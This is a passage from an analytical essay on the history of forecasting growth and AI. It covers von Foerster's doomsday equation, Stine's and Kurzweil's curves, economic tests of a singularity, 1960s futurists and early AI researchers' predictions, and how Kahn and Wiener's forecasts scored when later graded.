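For about thirty years the forecast looked accurate, or even cautious. The systems scientist Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1975 piece in *Science* on whether doomsday was on target and a 1987 piece titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), put the turning point at around 1993. The two results are compatible because the curves crossed at about that time, and the exact year depends on the population estimates used.

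But the cause of the growth had changed long before the totals showed it. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, noted that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Under the formula, the growth rate should have kept rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000. The population started out ahead of the curve, so even without that acceleration it took three decades to fall behind. In 1987 the totals still seemed to support the theory, although the growth rate had already refuted it.

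The formula would have failed soon in any case. According to Shendruk, it required the population to double in five years in 2016 and in six months by late 2025. Even if nobody died, a population could not grow faster than its birth rate, and the highest national birth rates are around 5 percent of the population a year. The formula's growth rate passed 5 percent in 2007.

According to Cohen, the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time and keep families at a little above two children. Birth rates have since fallen to slightly less than half their 1960 level, mostly without any such mechanism. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday"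 equation*, argued that von Foerster never believed the date and expected something to keep the population in bounds. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper did say that the population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had in the last two millennia. The press took it more literally. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest to cry extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations".

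Von Foerster's fit was evidence of a real feedback loop. For most of history, more people probably meant more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. But almost none of the data came from societies where families had the means and the wish to be smaller, so the fit could not show whether the loop would continue under those conditions. A fitted curve summarizes only the range that was measured, and von Foerster's group extended theirs to population sizes nobody had yet seen.

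The paper argued that the extrapolation was small because the date was only 4 percent beyond the last observation on a time scale of two thousand years. Over that interval, however, the projected population rose from three billion to infinity.

### Stine's speed curve

Stine used much less data and reached an even stranger conclusion. In a 1961 essay, excerpted in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plotted the top speed of people and their vehicles: about 10 miles an hour for a runner in 30,000 BC, 30 for a horse in 2000 BC, 128 for a train in 1905, 500 for an aeroplane in the late 1930s, then the speed of sound in 1947. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. He extended the curve and found that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982, a forecast he said might be too conservative.

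Stine had reasons to trust the curve. By his account, officers at the US Air Force's research office used it in 1953 to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did so then. Stine expected a person in orbit in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin went up that April. Experts had predicted much slower progress than occurred. Just after Sputnik, the director of a planetarium in Philadelphia predicted a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000.

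Stine also noticed that the top speed of each kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off at a practical limit, and that each time a new kind took over. The overall curve kept rising only because people kept inventing new kinds of vehicle. He had no idea what would come after the rocket, but he inferred from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years.

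No such breakthrough came. In 1982 the record for crewed flight was still the 24,791 miles an hour that the crew of Apollo 10 had reached in 1969, less than a twenty-five-thousandth of the speed of light, and no crew since has gone much faster. Physicists had known since 1905 that nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, so the infinite speed on Stine's curve was impossible. But the curve failed far below that limit, when rocket speeds levelled off, as those of earlier vehicles had, and nobody built a successor.

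Besides the speed curve, he had others, which implied that each person would control the energy output of the whole sun by 1981 and that people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident. He sensibly warned against relying on a single curve and assuming that nothing else would change, but his remedy was to add more curves of the same shape. They all went to infinity before 2000, and he took their agreement as support for his forecasts.

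Stine thought computers might have four billion circuits by 1970, the number he credited to the human brain. Engineers were nowhere near that in 1970, but by the 2010s they could put more than four billion transistors on one chip. It is still risky to cite computing as proof that technological growth curves hold. In 1961 it was one of several curves that looked equally steep, and forecasters now talk about it largely because it is the one that kept going.

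### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, has the same structure as Stine's speed curve. Computing moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, and as it levels off, the pressure to keep improving leads to the next. Kurzweil claimed that progress across the whole chain is at least exponential, because people use each generation of tools to build the next one faster. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the exponent itself grows exponentially, as a review on the website Fourmilab noted.

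Even that kind of growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil had to choose the level of computing power that would mark the singularity. In the 2005 book he estimated that imitating a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which $1,000 would buy by around 2020, and he expected machines that could pass for human by 2029. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all human brains combined. The world would then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines. Together, the machines built that year would be a billion times as powerful as all of humanity, so he set the singularity at 2045.

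Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes about 33 doublings. For these to fit into 25 years, the computing a dollar buys has to double every nine months throughout. If it doubles every two years, it reaches the same level in about 2086. The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the threshold. With nine-month doublings, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by only seven or eight years.

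In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045. Good's dates had receded within a few years, so holding two dates for nearly two decades is unusual. (Graders have been less generous to his many other predictions than he was himself.)

The chain of S-curves is a good answer to the common objection that Moore's law must end because transistors can't shrink forever. The trend can continue after one technology reaches its limit, as it had already done four times. But this answer depends on there always being a next technology that arrives on time. Stine could point to at least as many successful transitions, from running to riding to trains to aeroplanes to rockets.

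Kurzweil also applied the law far beyond computing. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere, in economic output and the number of cell phones as well as in transistors. The boldest example is Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the early universe to the present, with steadily shrinking gaps between them. He drew it from fifteen lists by different authors, many of which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected.

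In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis treated the milestones as equally important and measured the complexity each one added by how soon the next followed. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results, and preferred the logistic curve partly because it fitted better and partly for common-sense reasons. On that curve, change had already reached its fastest pace and would slow from then on. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued more generally that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that an exponential is only the early part of one.

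The problem from the start of the section appears here in a real dataset, where the same milestones imply a singularity on one curve and a slowdown on the other. Modis's version is not obviously more reliable. He also inferred from it that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but a list of memorable events is weak evidence for that claim.

The milestones are also weak data. People remember recent events in more detail, so they list the transistor and the internet separately but may sum up a hundred thousand years of toolmaking in one entry. This would make the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present even if change had been steady. The chart also counts time backwards from today, so anyone who had drawn it in 1900 with the milestones popular then would probably have seen events cluster around 1900, much as Adams did.

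*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compared today's AI forecasters with the computer modellers who predicted collapse in the 1970s, and complained that charts and simulations give both groups an "illusory objectivity". The criticism fits the milestone chart well, but it is a weaker objection to the trend in the price of computing, which Kurzweil could measure.

### Whether the economy shows it

A singularity that matters to people should eventually affect what they buy and earn. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in final form in 2021. He asked how easily information can replace other goods. If people readily switch to information as it gets cheaper, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate, and total growth speeds up. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts hold growth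 back. The same question arises in production, where cheap machines could replace workers or only assist them.

In the first case, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, firms should use more capital for each unit of output, and owners of capital should take a rising share of income. Nordhaus tested these and a few related predictions, mostly on American data, and most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. The share of income going to capital and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, as predicted, but so slowly that a singularity would be on the order of a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

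His method avoids von Foerster's mistake of 1987 because it measures whether growth rates are rising, as well as totals. But his data end before companies adopted language models, so they provide little evidence about those models' effects in 2026.

The Australian economist John Quiggin made a simpler version of the argument ten years before Nordhaus. It depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is one, people buy twice as much when the price halves, so they spend the same amount. Each halving of the price multiplies spending by 2^(elasticity − 1), so spending falls by 7 percent at an elasticity of 0.9, rises by 7 percent at 1.1, and doubles at 2.

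Small differences in the price elasticity of demand for computing add up over time. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of the economy, its price halves every two years and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 2, computing would reach half the economy in about seven years. With 1.1 it would take more than sixty years, and with 0.9 it would never happen. Moore's law is the same in all three cases, so a curve of computing power can't by itself predict a break in human affairs.

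Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, judged that the elasticity was a bit greater than one, "but not a lot". Information technology had taken a much larger share of investment, but the part of the economy it mainly drove was still small. He didn't rule out the other outcome, and noted that even a small chance of it would raise the average growth forecast considerably. A week later he posted a draft review of Kurzweil's book on the blog Crooked Timber.

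He then forgot about the review until an AI search turned it up. On 19 October 2026 he reissued it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that put superhuman AI twenty years away, like fusion power. His elasticity argument doesn't support that subtitle, because it concerns how much of the economy computing will take over, and AI could outdo people at many things while spending on it stayed modest. On 29 November he reposted the review again in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a more careful introduction that described two outcomes. Superintelligent agents could make AI grow until it took over the economy, or AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second a bit more plausible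 but said nobody could be sure.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kurzweil's date requires the same nine-month doubling time, but for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI's figure also reflects companies buying more chips, and a company can't double its budget every year or two for decades.

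The growth rate has also fallen, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage rate to rise, so this series currently doesn't fit a forecast of infinite growth. Another Epoch AI estimate, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), is higher because newer chips are especially good at running AI agents, but the group expects that growth to slow as well. METR, however, found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both findings can be right, since researchers can find better algorithms faster while the supply of chips grows more slowly.

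Neither estimate settles Quiggin's question. Companies buy chips because they expect customers, so counting chips only shows how confident the companies are. The answer depends on whether customers' total spending keeps rising as the price of each computation falls.

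## What futurists predicted in the 1960s and 1970s

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine forecast the future on the side. By the mid-1960s, other people were forecasting for a living, with clients, staff and published methods.

### Forecasting becomes a profession

The RAND Corporation in California began as the research arm of the US Air Force. Its analysts had to plan for a war between two nuclear powers. Nobody had ever fought one, so they relied on war games, written scenarios and structured surveys of experts instead of experience. Herman Kahn, who made his name there as a nuclear strategist, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Muehlhauser (2016) recounted in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the institute soon employed at least 80 people, and that Kahn began to turn from nuclear war to the long-range future in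 the mid-1960s. The institute still worked for the military, and *Time* magazine listed the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense among its clients.

In January 1964 Lawrence K. Frank, a retired foundation official, proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a commission to start work on a new social philosophy for the year 2000. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who agreed to chair it, doubted that a commission could do that. Bell was bothered that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if they were new, when researchers had seen both coming, and he wanted the Commission on the Year 2000 to spot such problems early. The members met in October 1965 and February 1966. Their papers and edited conversations filled *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the academy's journal, *Daedalus*.

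By 1967, predictions about the year 2000 were popular, and Bell feared that they would become a "hoola-hoop craze". The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was promising housewives a robot maid with one large eye, and speakers at a cosmetics luncheon expected women to wear live butterflies in their hair. Bell wrote that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology. He expected America's gadgets in 2000 to be more like those of 1967 than different.

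Bell named technology as one of four sources of social change. The others were the spread of existing goods and privileges to more people, structural changes such as the growth of central government, and relations with the rest of the world, which he thought were perhaps the most important and certainly the hardest to predict. He expected people to look things up, order goods and pay bills through tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, connected to giant central computers. He thought this would change intellectual life and organisations more than people's daily lives.

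One member, Paul Ylvisaker of the Ford Foundation, said that the group was accepting an age of accelerating change, "and we are accelerating it". He asked whether they should consider how to slow Americans down, but the next speaker talked about budget forecasts instead.

The oceanographer Roger Revelle expected the air in 2000 to hold about 25 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1900, which is almost exactly what happened. But his estimate of the resulting warming ranged from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees. He could extrapolate the rise in carbon dioxide because he knew that burning fuel caused it and had little reason to expect people to stop. The warming depended on how the climate works, which he couldn't learn from past emissions.

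### How Kahn and Wiener built *The Year 2000*

The Hudson Institute supplied the commission with hypothetical futures. Kahn and Anthony Wiener, a sociologist on his staff, summarised them in *Daedalus* and published the full version as *The Year 2000* in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener started from what they called a multifold trend, made up of thirteen long-term trends in Western society. These included the accumulation of scientific knowledge, rising affluence, urbanisation, literacy, a growing capacity for mass destruction and a faster tempo of change. They traced most of these back hundreds of years and assumed the trends would continue for at least another thirty-three. Next they projected population, output and similar quantities for each major country. They combined the trends and projections into a "surprise-free" future, the Standard World, and then wrote eight variations in which the world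 was more integrated, more inward-looking or in greater disarray.

The projection for the United States started from a gross national product of $692 billion in 1965 and ranged from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion by 2000 in constant dollars, or growth of 2.2 to 5.1 percent a year. The forecasters' best estimate was close to the top of that range. The economy actually grew a little more than threefold, or about 3.4 percent a year. They did better on world population. Extending the trend gave them 7.2 billion people in 2000, which they lowered to 6.4 billion after considering other evidence. The actual figure was 6.1 billion.

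Kahn and Wiener knew the weakness of the method. They asked what a sensible person would have projected in 1900 and in 1933, and listed what happened instead, including two world wars, the Depression, fascism and the end of the colonial empires. They conceded that almost nobody would have predicted most of this, and that thirty-three years without surprises would be very surprising. If a projection relies on twenty independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely, the chance that they all hold is about 12 percent.

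The most famous part of the book is a list of one hundred technical innovations that the authors thought very likely by 2000. They had help with it from Stine, who had predicted near-infinite speed by 1982. These are some of the entries on computers and electronics, in the Daedalus version:

- "Pervasive business use of computers for the storage, processing, and retrieval of information"
- shared computers that homes and businesses could use "on a metered basis"
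- computers for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and to some degree "as a general intellectual collaborator"
- automated banking and credit in real time
- home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world
- personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones"

The same list includes programmed dreams, human hibernation for months or years, and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night, but not a machine as intelligent as a person. In the book, Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence among twenty-five further possibilities that they considered less likely.

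Kahn and Wiener measured computer performance by combining memory with speed, and by that measure it had been rising tenfold every two or three years. If that continued to the end of the century, computers would improve by a factor of between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion, and they wrote that people would then have to rethink every current idea about the limits of computers. They expected machines to match or surpass some human intellectual abilities by 2000. But they did not use the hardware trend to predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence, as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later did.

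It is unclear how confident they were. They wrote that responsible people could be found to argue for each of the hundred items, and that "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser drew on the shorter list, whose items they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from 17 to 83 percent. If those items were all less likely than the hundred, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83 percent. This inference takes a casual remark about betting a little too strictly, and elsewhere in the book they denied that they were predicting anything in particular. But they did write "almost certainly" in Daedalus. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about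 the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel of judges later accepted fewer than half of the hundred.

Kahn and Wiener called the first twenty-five items on the list fairly clear examples of progress. They considered the next twenty-five controversial and noted that many people would want governments to restrain or discourage them. These included nuclear explosives for excavation, new surveillance techniques, and choosing the sex of unborn children. Yet they rated the controversial items just as likely as the others, giving almost no weight to the possibility that governments would try to stop them. In practice, they assumed the autonomy thesis, but they held the social-effect thesis much more loosely, since their Standard World allowed for eight different political outcomes with roughly the same technology.

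### Iklé's test for a good prediction

The strategist Fred Iklé, also a member of the commission, asked how to tell a good prediction from a bad one. He thought accuracy was not enough, since a forecaster can make any number of true but useless predictions. He wanted what he called guiding predictions, which compare the consequences of different actions. He thought many writings on the future were collections of random predictions that satisfied curiosity but did not affect anyone's choices. Kahn and Wiener's list of one hundred fits that description fairly well.

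Iklé also separated predictions about facts from predictions about what the facts would mean to people. A school board can predict both the number of pupils next year and how crowded they will feel. A perfume-maker can predict the boiling point of a new chemical but not whether anyone will like the smell. Iklé thought that committees of learned men did badly at both kinds of prediction when they tried to forecast the social effects of technology. For example, almost everyone in 1967 predicted great exploits in space by 2000, but he could imagine the public taking as little interest in a new one as in a new dam in Oklahoma, which would interest the contractors and get a short item at the back of the newspaper.

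Iklé applied the same scepticism to his colleagues. The commission's agenda was almost identical to that of President Johnson's Great Society, announced the year before, which suggested to him that forecasters study whatever has caused trouble recently. He added that nearly all contemporary predictions were about the growing power of technology, and admitted that he found this idea convincing too. So even the commission's critic of its methods more or less accepted the autonomy thesis, though he had doubts about the social-effect thesis.

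He acknowledged that his standard is hard to apply in practice. Judging whether a guiding prediction was good requires knowing how things would have gone with different advice, and usually nobody can find that out.

### What the founders of AI promised

Researchers trying to build thinking machines made bolder predictions than the professional forecasters did. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, who worked at both the Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable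 aesthetic value. He also predicted that, by then, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show what Simon based this on. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, found proofs in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers, played chess at a basic level or composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", but said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that in a "visible future", which he did not date, they would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

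Simon's chess forecast took forty years to come true rather than ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon had also expected too much from chess itself. Muehlhauser found in histories of the field that some early researchers thought whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue could only play chess. People who knew the game well were less impressed even in the 1950s. One of them recalls reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing, according to the *Herbert Simon* page of a chess programming wiki.

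In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote the sentence alone, as the online series *This week in The History of AI* does, but Simon was describing only what would be technologically possible. He wrote that, for economic reasons, people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with customers face to face and solving some kinds of unusual problems.

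This is the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast. A firm with a limited number of machines will put them on the accounts and pay people to dig. Muehlhauser took the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. But comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so the passage doesn't weaken the technical claim, which failed by 1980 as written. What it does show is that Simon didn't think technology alone would decide who worked. In his account costs decided that, and he expected people to remain employed beside machines that could replace any one of them. (Comparative advantage guarantees people something to do, though not a good wage for it.)

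Marvin Minsky gave looser dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which puts the deadline sometime in the 1990s. His wording gave human choice no role. He described people as already immersed in a technological revolution, and went straight from the programs of the day to a time when few parts of the intellect would be beyond machines.

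### Doubters within computing, and Dreyfus

These quotations give a distorted picture of the field because researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser noted that most early AI papers don't mention timing. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was one of the more careful researchers who did. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. Licklider proposed using the interval for close partnerships between people and computers. He allowed five years to develop these and fifteen to use them, but added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

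At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky argued that an IBM 704 with more memory might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He said he doubted it but would bet that the machine would eventually read handwriting faster than people. "These are nice bets", answered John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, "but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce said he was no expert on computers, though he later wrote the commission's paper on communication.

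Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, raised a more technical objection at the same event. Computers of the time did one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection could stop them, whereas a brain works in parallel and tolerates damage. He suspected that good pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of machine, in which no single component had an easily described job. Neural networks fit that description closely. But Shannon thought such a machine would be very hard to invent, and in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two.

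The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the harshest criticism, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965), which was published by RAND, Newell's other employer. Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each succeeded quickly with simple cases, then run into difficulty, and then made very little progress. Researchers treated the early success as the start of continuous progress, which Dreyfus compared to a man climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

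Dreyfus argued that programs counted through possibilities and people did not. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁸, or about 650 billion, lines of play. A good human player notices the few moves that matter without first examining the rest. Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could capture this ability to tell the essential from the inessential, or people's background awareness of a situation and tolerance for ambiguity. Two years before the deadline for Simon's chess forecast, he pointed out that the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner.

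Dreyfus lost to an MIT chess program in 1967, which delighted his opponents but did little to refute him, since he had described the programs of 1965 accurately. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 is stronger evidence against him. It won largely by searching some 200 million positions a second, so faster hardware took that method much further than he had expected. Muehlhauser, who expected little from a critique of AI by a philosopher in Dreyfus's tradition, read the 1965 paper and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules. The paper is therefore a strong case against the methods of 1965 but a much weaker one against machines that learn from examples.

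### A disputed quotation in *Life*

The best-known forecast of the period is probably one attributed to Minsky that he never made. On 20 November 1970, the magazine Life (1970) published "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", an article by Brad Darrach about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. This is the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, with a deadline of 1978. Darrach added that other researchers thought the forecast a bit wishful and suggested fifteen years instead.

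Minsky denied the quotation at once and wrote a long rebuttal, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". His word alone would not settle the matter, since the forecast was an embarrassment by then. But Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, also said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said Darrach never saw a demonstration, because the team was changing computers during his visit.

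Darrach (1970) also made easily checked mistakes in *Shaky, the first electronic person*. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from the earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The researchers' actual goals were ambitious too. Their proposal, excerpted on a website about early robots under the title *1967*, aimed for machines that would gather information in hostile environments between 1970 and 1980.

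The forecast does resemble things Minsky said, and he remembered believing in 1970 that intelligent machines might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no source for that line earlier than 1981. So Minsky may well have told Darrach something optimistic. But nobody should attribute the quotation's words or dates to him, and people still do. *This week in The History of AI* repeats the quotation without mentioning the denial. Critics also use it to show that AI researchers always overpromise, but it is the weakest evidence in a record that includes Simon's signed and dated forecasts.

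### Toffler's overload and the electrical sublime

Public attitudes toward technology changed while these forecasts were reaching their deadlines. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) describes confidence in everything new in the early 1960s, followed by a turn against technology in universities and popular culture around 1970. Skinner, who openly favors AI, found this ironic because the field was making some of its best progress at the time.

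*Future Shock* (1970), by the journalist Alvin Toffler, sold millions of copies. It belongs to both moods because it accepted nearly all the forecasts of abundance but asked whether people could cope if they came true. Toffler used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. To show the acceleration, he divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of some 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves, and large numbers of people saw a printed word only in the last six. He also used a series of top speeds, from the camel to the space capsule, much like the one that had misled Stine.

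As evidence of harm, Toffler relied on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to life events and found that people with high totals were more likely to fall ill. The death of a spouse counted 100 points, divorce 73 and moving house 20. This suggests that upheaval is bad for people, but it is much weaker evidence for future shock, because people also lost spouses in earlier centuries, usually at younger ages.

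Toffler called technology a "great, growling engine of change" but wrote that it was not the only one. He did not think the course of technology was fixed, since he wanted the public to screen new technologies before their release and to debate long-range goals in assemblies. But he made a strong claim about social effects, arguing that the speed of change itself does the damage, almost regardless of what is changing or who chose it.

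That same year James Carey and John Quirk, two scholars of communication, published "The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution" in *The American Scholar*. They were responding to writers such as Marshall McLuhan, who expected electronics to decentralise society, restore communities and bring people into harmony with nature. They showed that nineteenth-century writers had promised Americans much the same from machinery. When factories brought slums and concentrated ownership instead, writers made the same promise about electricity, which they said would undo the damage. Carey and Quirk called this the rhetoric of the electrical sublime.

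This history weakens the reasoning behind the forecasts but doesn't refute them, since a promise that failed twice can still come true the third time. If people drew the same optimistic conclusion from steam, electric power and computers, they can hardly have based it on the particular properties of computers. Carey and Quirk thought that electronics in practice helped large organisations centralise control, and that intellectuals who celebrated the electronic revolution were doing publicity for the companies and agencies that owned the equipment. They rejected both theses of technological determinism because they thought the results depended on politics and on who owned the machines.

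### From abundance to collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used some of the same trends as Kahn but reached the opposite conclusion. The team worked at MIT for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists, and based its forecast on a computer model called World3. The model tracked population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution, using the current values at each step to calculate the next ones. For example, more capital produced more goods and used up resources faster, and scarcer resources took more capital to extract. The team simulated the years 1900 to 2100.

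When historical trends continued in the computer model used for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), industry grew until it had to spend so much on obtaining resources that it could no longer replace its worn-out machines. Output fell, then food and medical care, and population followed some time in the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, industry lasted longer, but pollution caused a collapse. Growth still ended before 2100 when the model included cheap nuclear energy, recycling, pollution controls, higher farm yields and better birth control. The model became stable only when population and capital were also held constant.

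One of their calculations shows why the fixes made so little difference. At the rate of use around 1970, the known reserves of chromium would last *s* = 420 years. If use grows at a constant rate *r*, they last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years, which is 95 years when *r* is 2.6 percent. If geologists have missed four-fifths of the world's chromium, the full supply would last 2,100 years at constant use, but at growing use the extra chromium adds only 59 years, for a total of 154.

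*The Limits to Growth* made a conditional claim, that collapse would follow if growth continued unchanged, and was meant to help change that course, though many readers took it as a prophecy of doom. This is close to what Iklé meant by a guiding prediction. Kahn and Wiener had treated innovation as one of the long trends that continued by themselves. In World3, by contrast, it mostly arrived as a single improvement that the team switched on, after which population and capital kept growing exponentially and would eventually outstrip any fixed improvement.

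Researchers at the University of Sussex made this objection in 1973. They found that adding continuous technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Their version was no better supported by data on the next century than the original, but it showed that the disagreement was about technology. The same model could produce abundance or ruin, depending on whether technology improved at a steady percentage rate or only once. Kahn never doubted that it would improve at a steady rate. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he and two colleagues answered the MIT team by forecasting that by 2176 people almost everywhere would be numerous, rich and in control of the forces of nature.

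## How the old forecasts scored when graded

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they called very likely by 2000. Richard Albright of Bell Labs asked eight people from industry and universities to grade these forecasts independently on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser reproduced. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 ("What?") was short for "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the ratings for each forecast and accepted about 45 percent of the forecasts, those with an average of 2 or lower.

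Under this rule, a single dissent could fail a forecast that was true but dull. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and one gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. It would pass only if another judge found it remarkable as well as true.

The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst-rated forecasts were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation. The United States had tested nuclear excavation by 1967 but gave it up in the 1970s, largely because of fallout and public opposition, which Kahn and Wiener had hardly allowed for.

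### Why computing did best

Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field got above 50 percent. By contrast, Herbert Simon's and I. J. Good's promises about computers did not come true.

Forecasts about computing did not always overshoot. Kahn and Wiener listed things people would do with cheaper and faster machines, such as automated banking, and left human-level AI off the list. The forecasts that overshot were about machines that could think like people, and about medicine, space and many other subjects unrelated to computers.

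Albright attributed the high score to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communications equipment was steadily getting more capable and cheaper. This supports the narrower part of Ray Kurzweil's method, extending the price curve of computing. Aerospace also had steep trends in 1967, but its forecasts did no better than the rest. Albright's rule accounts for this because it also requires falling costs, and rockets had become faster without becoming cheap. Still, anyone using the rule in 1967 would have had to guess that computing would keep getting cheaper for another thirty-three years. Some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe, since many large businesses already used computers.

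### Other counts of the same list

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, regraded the hundred forecasts because Albright's figure seemed low. He and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67 percent. Grading strictly, by his own account, he found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. He didn't say why his own forecasts had done better, but one obvious possibility is that he had graded them himself. A political blogger's informal count, in Power Line's *Annals of Inane Predictions* (2015), came to about a third.

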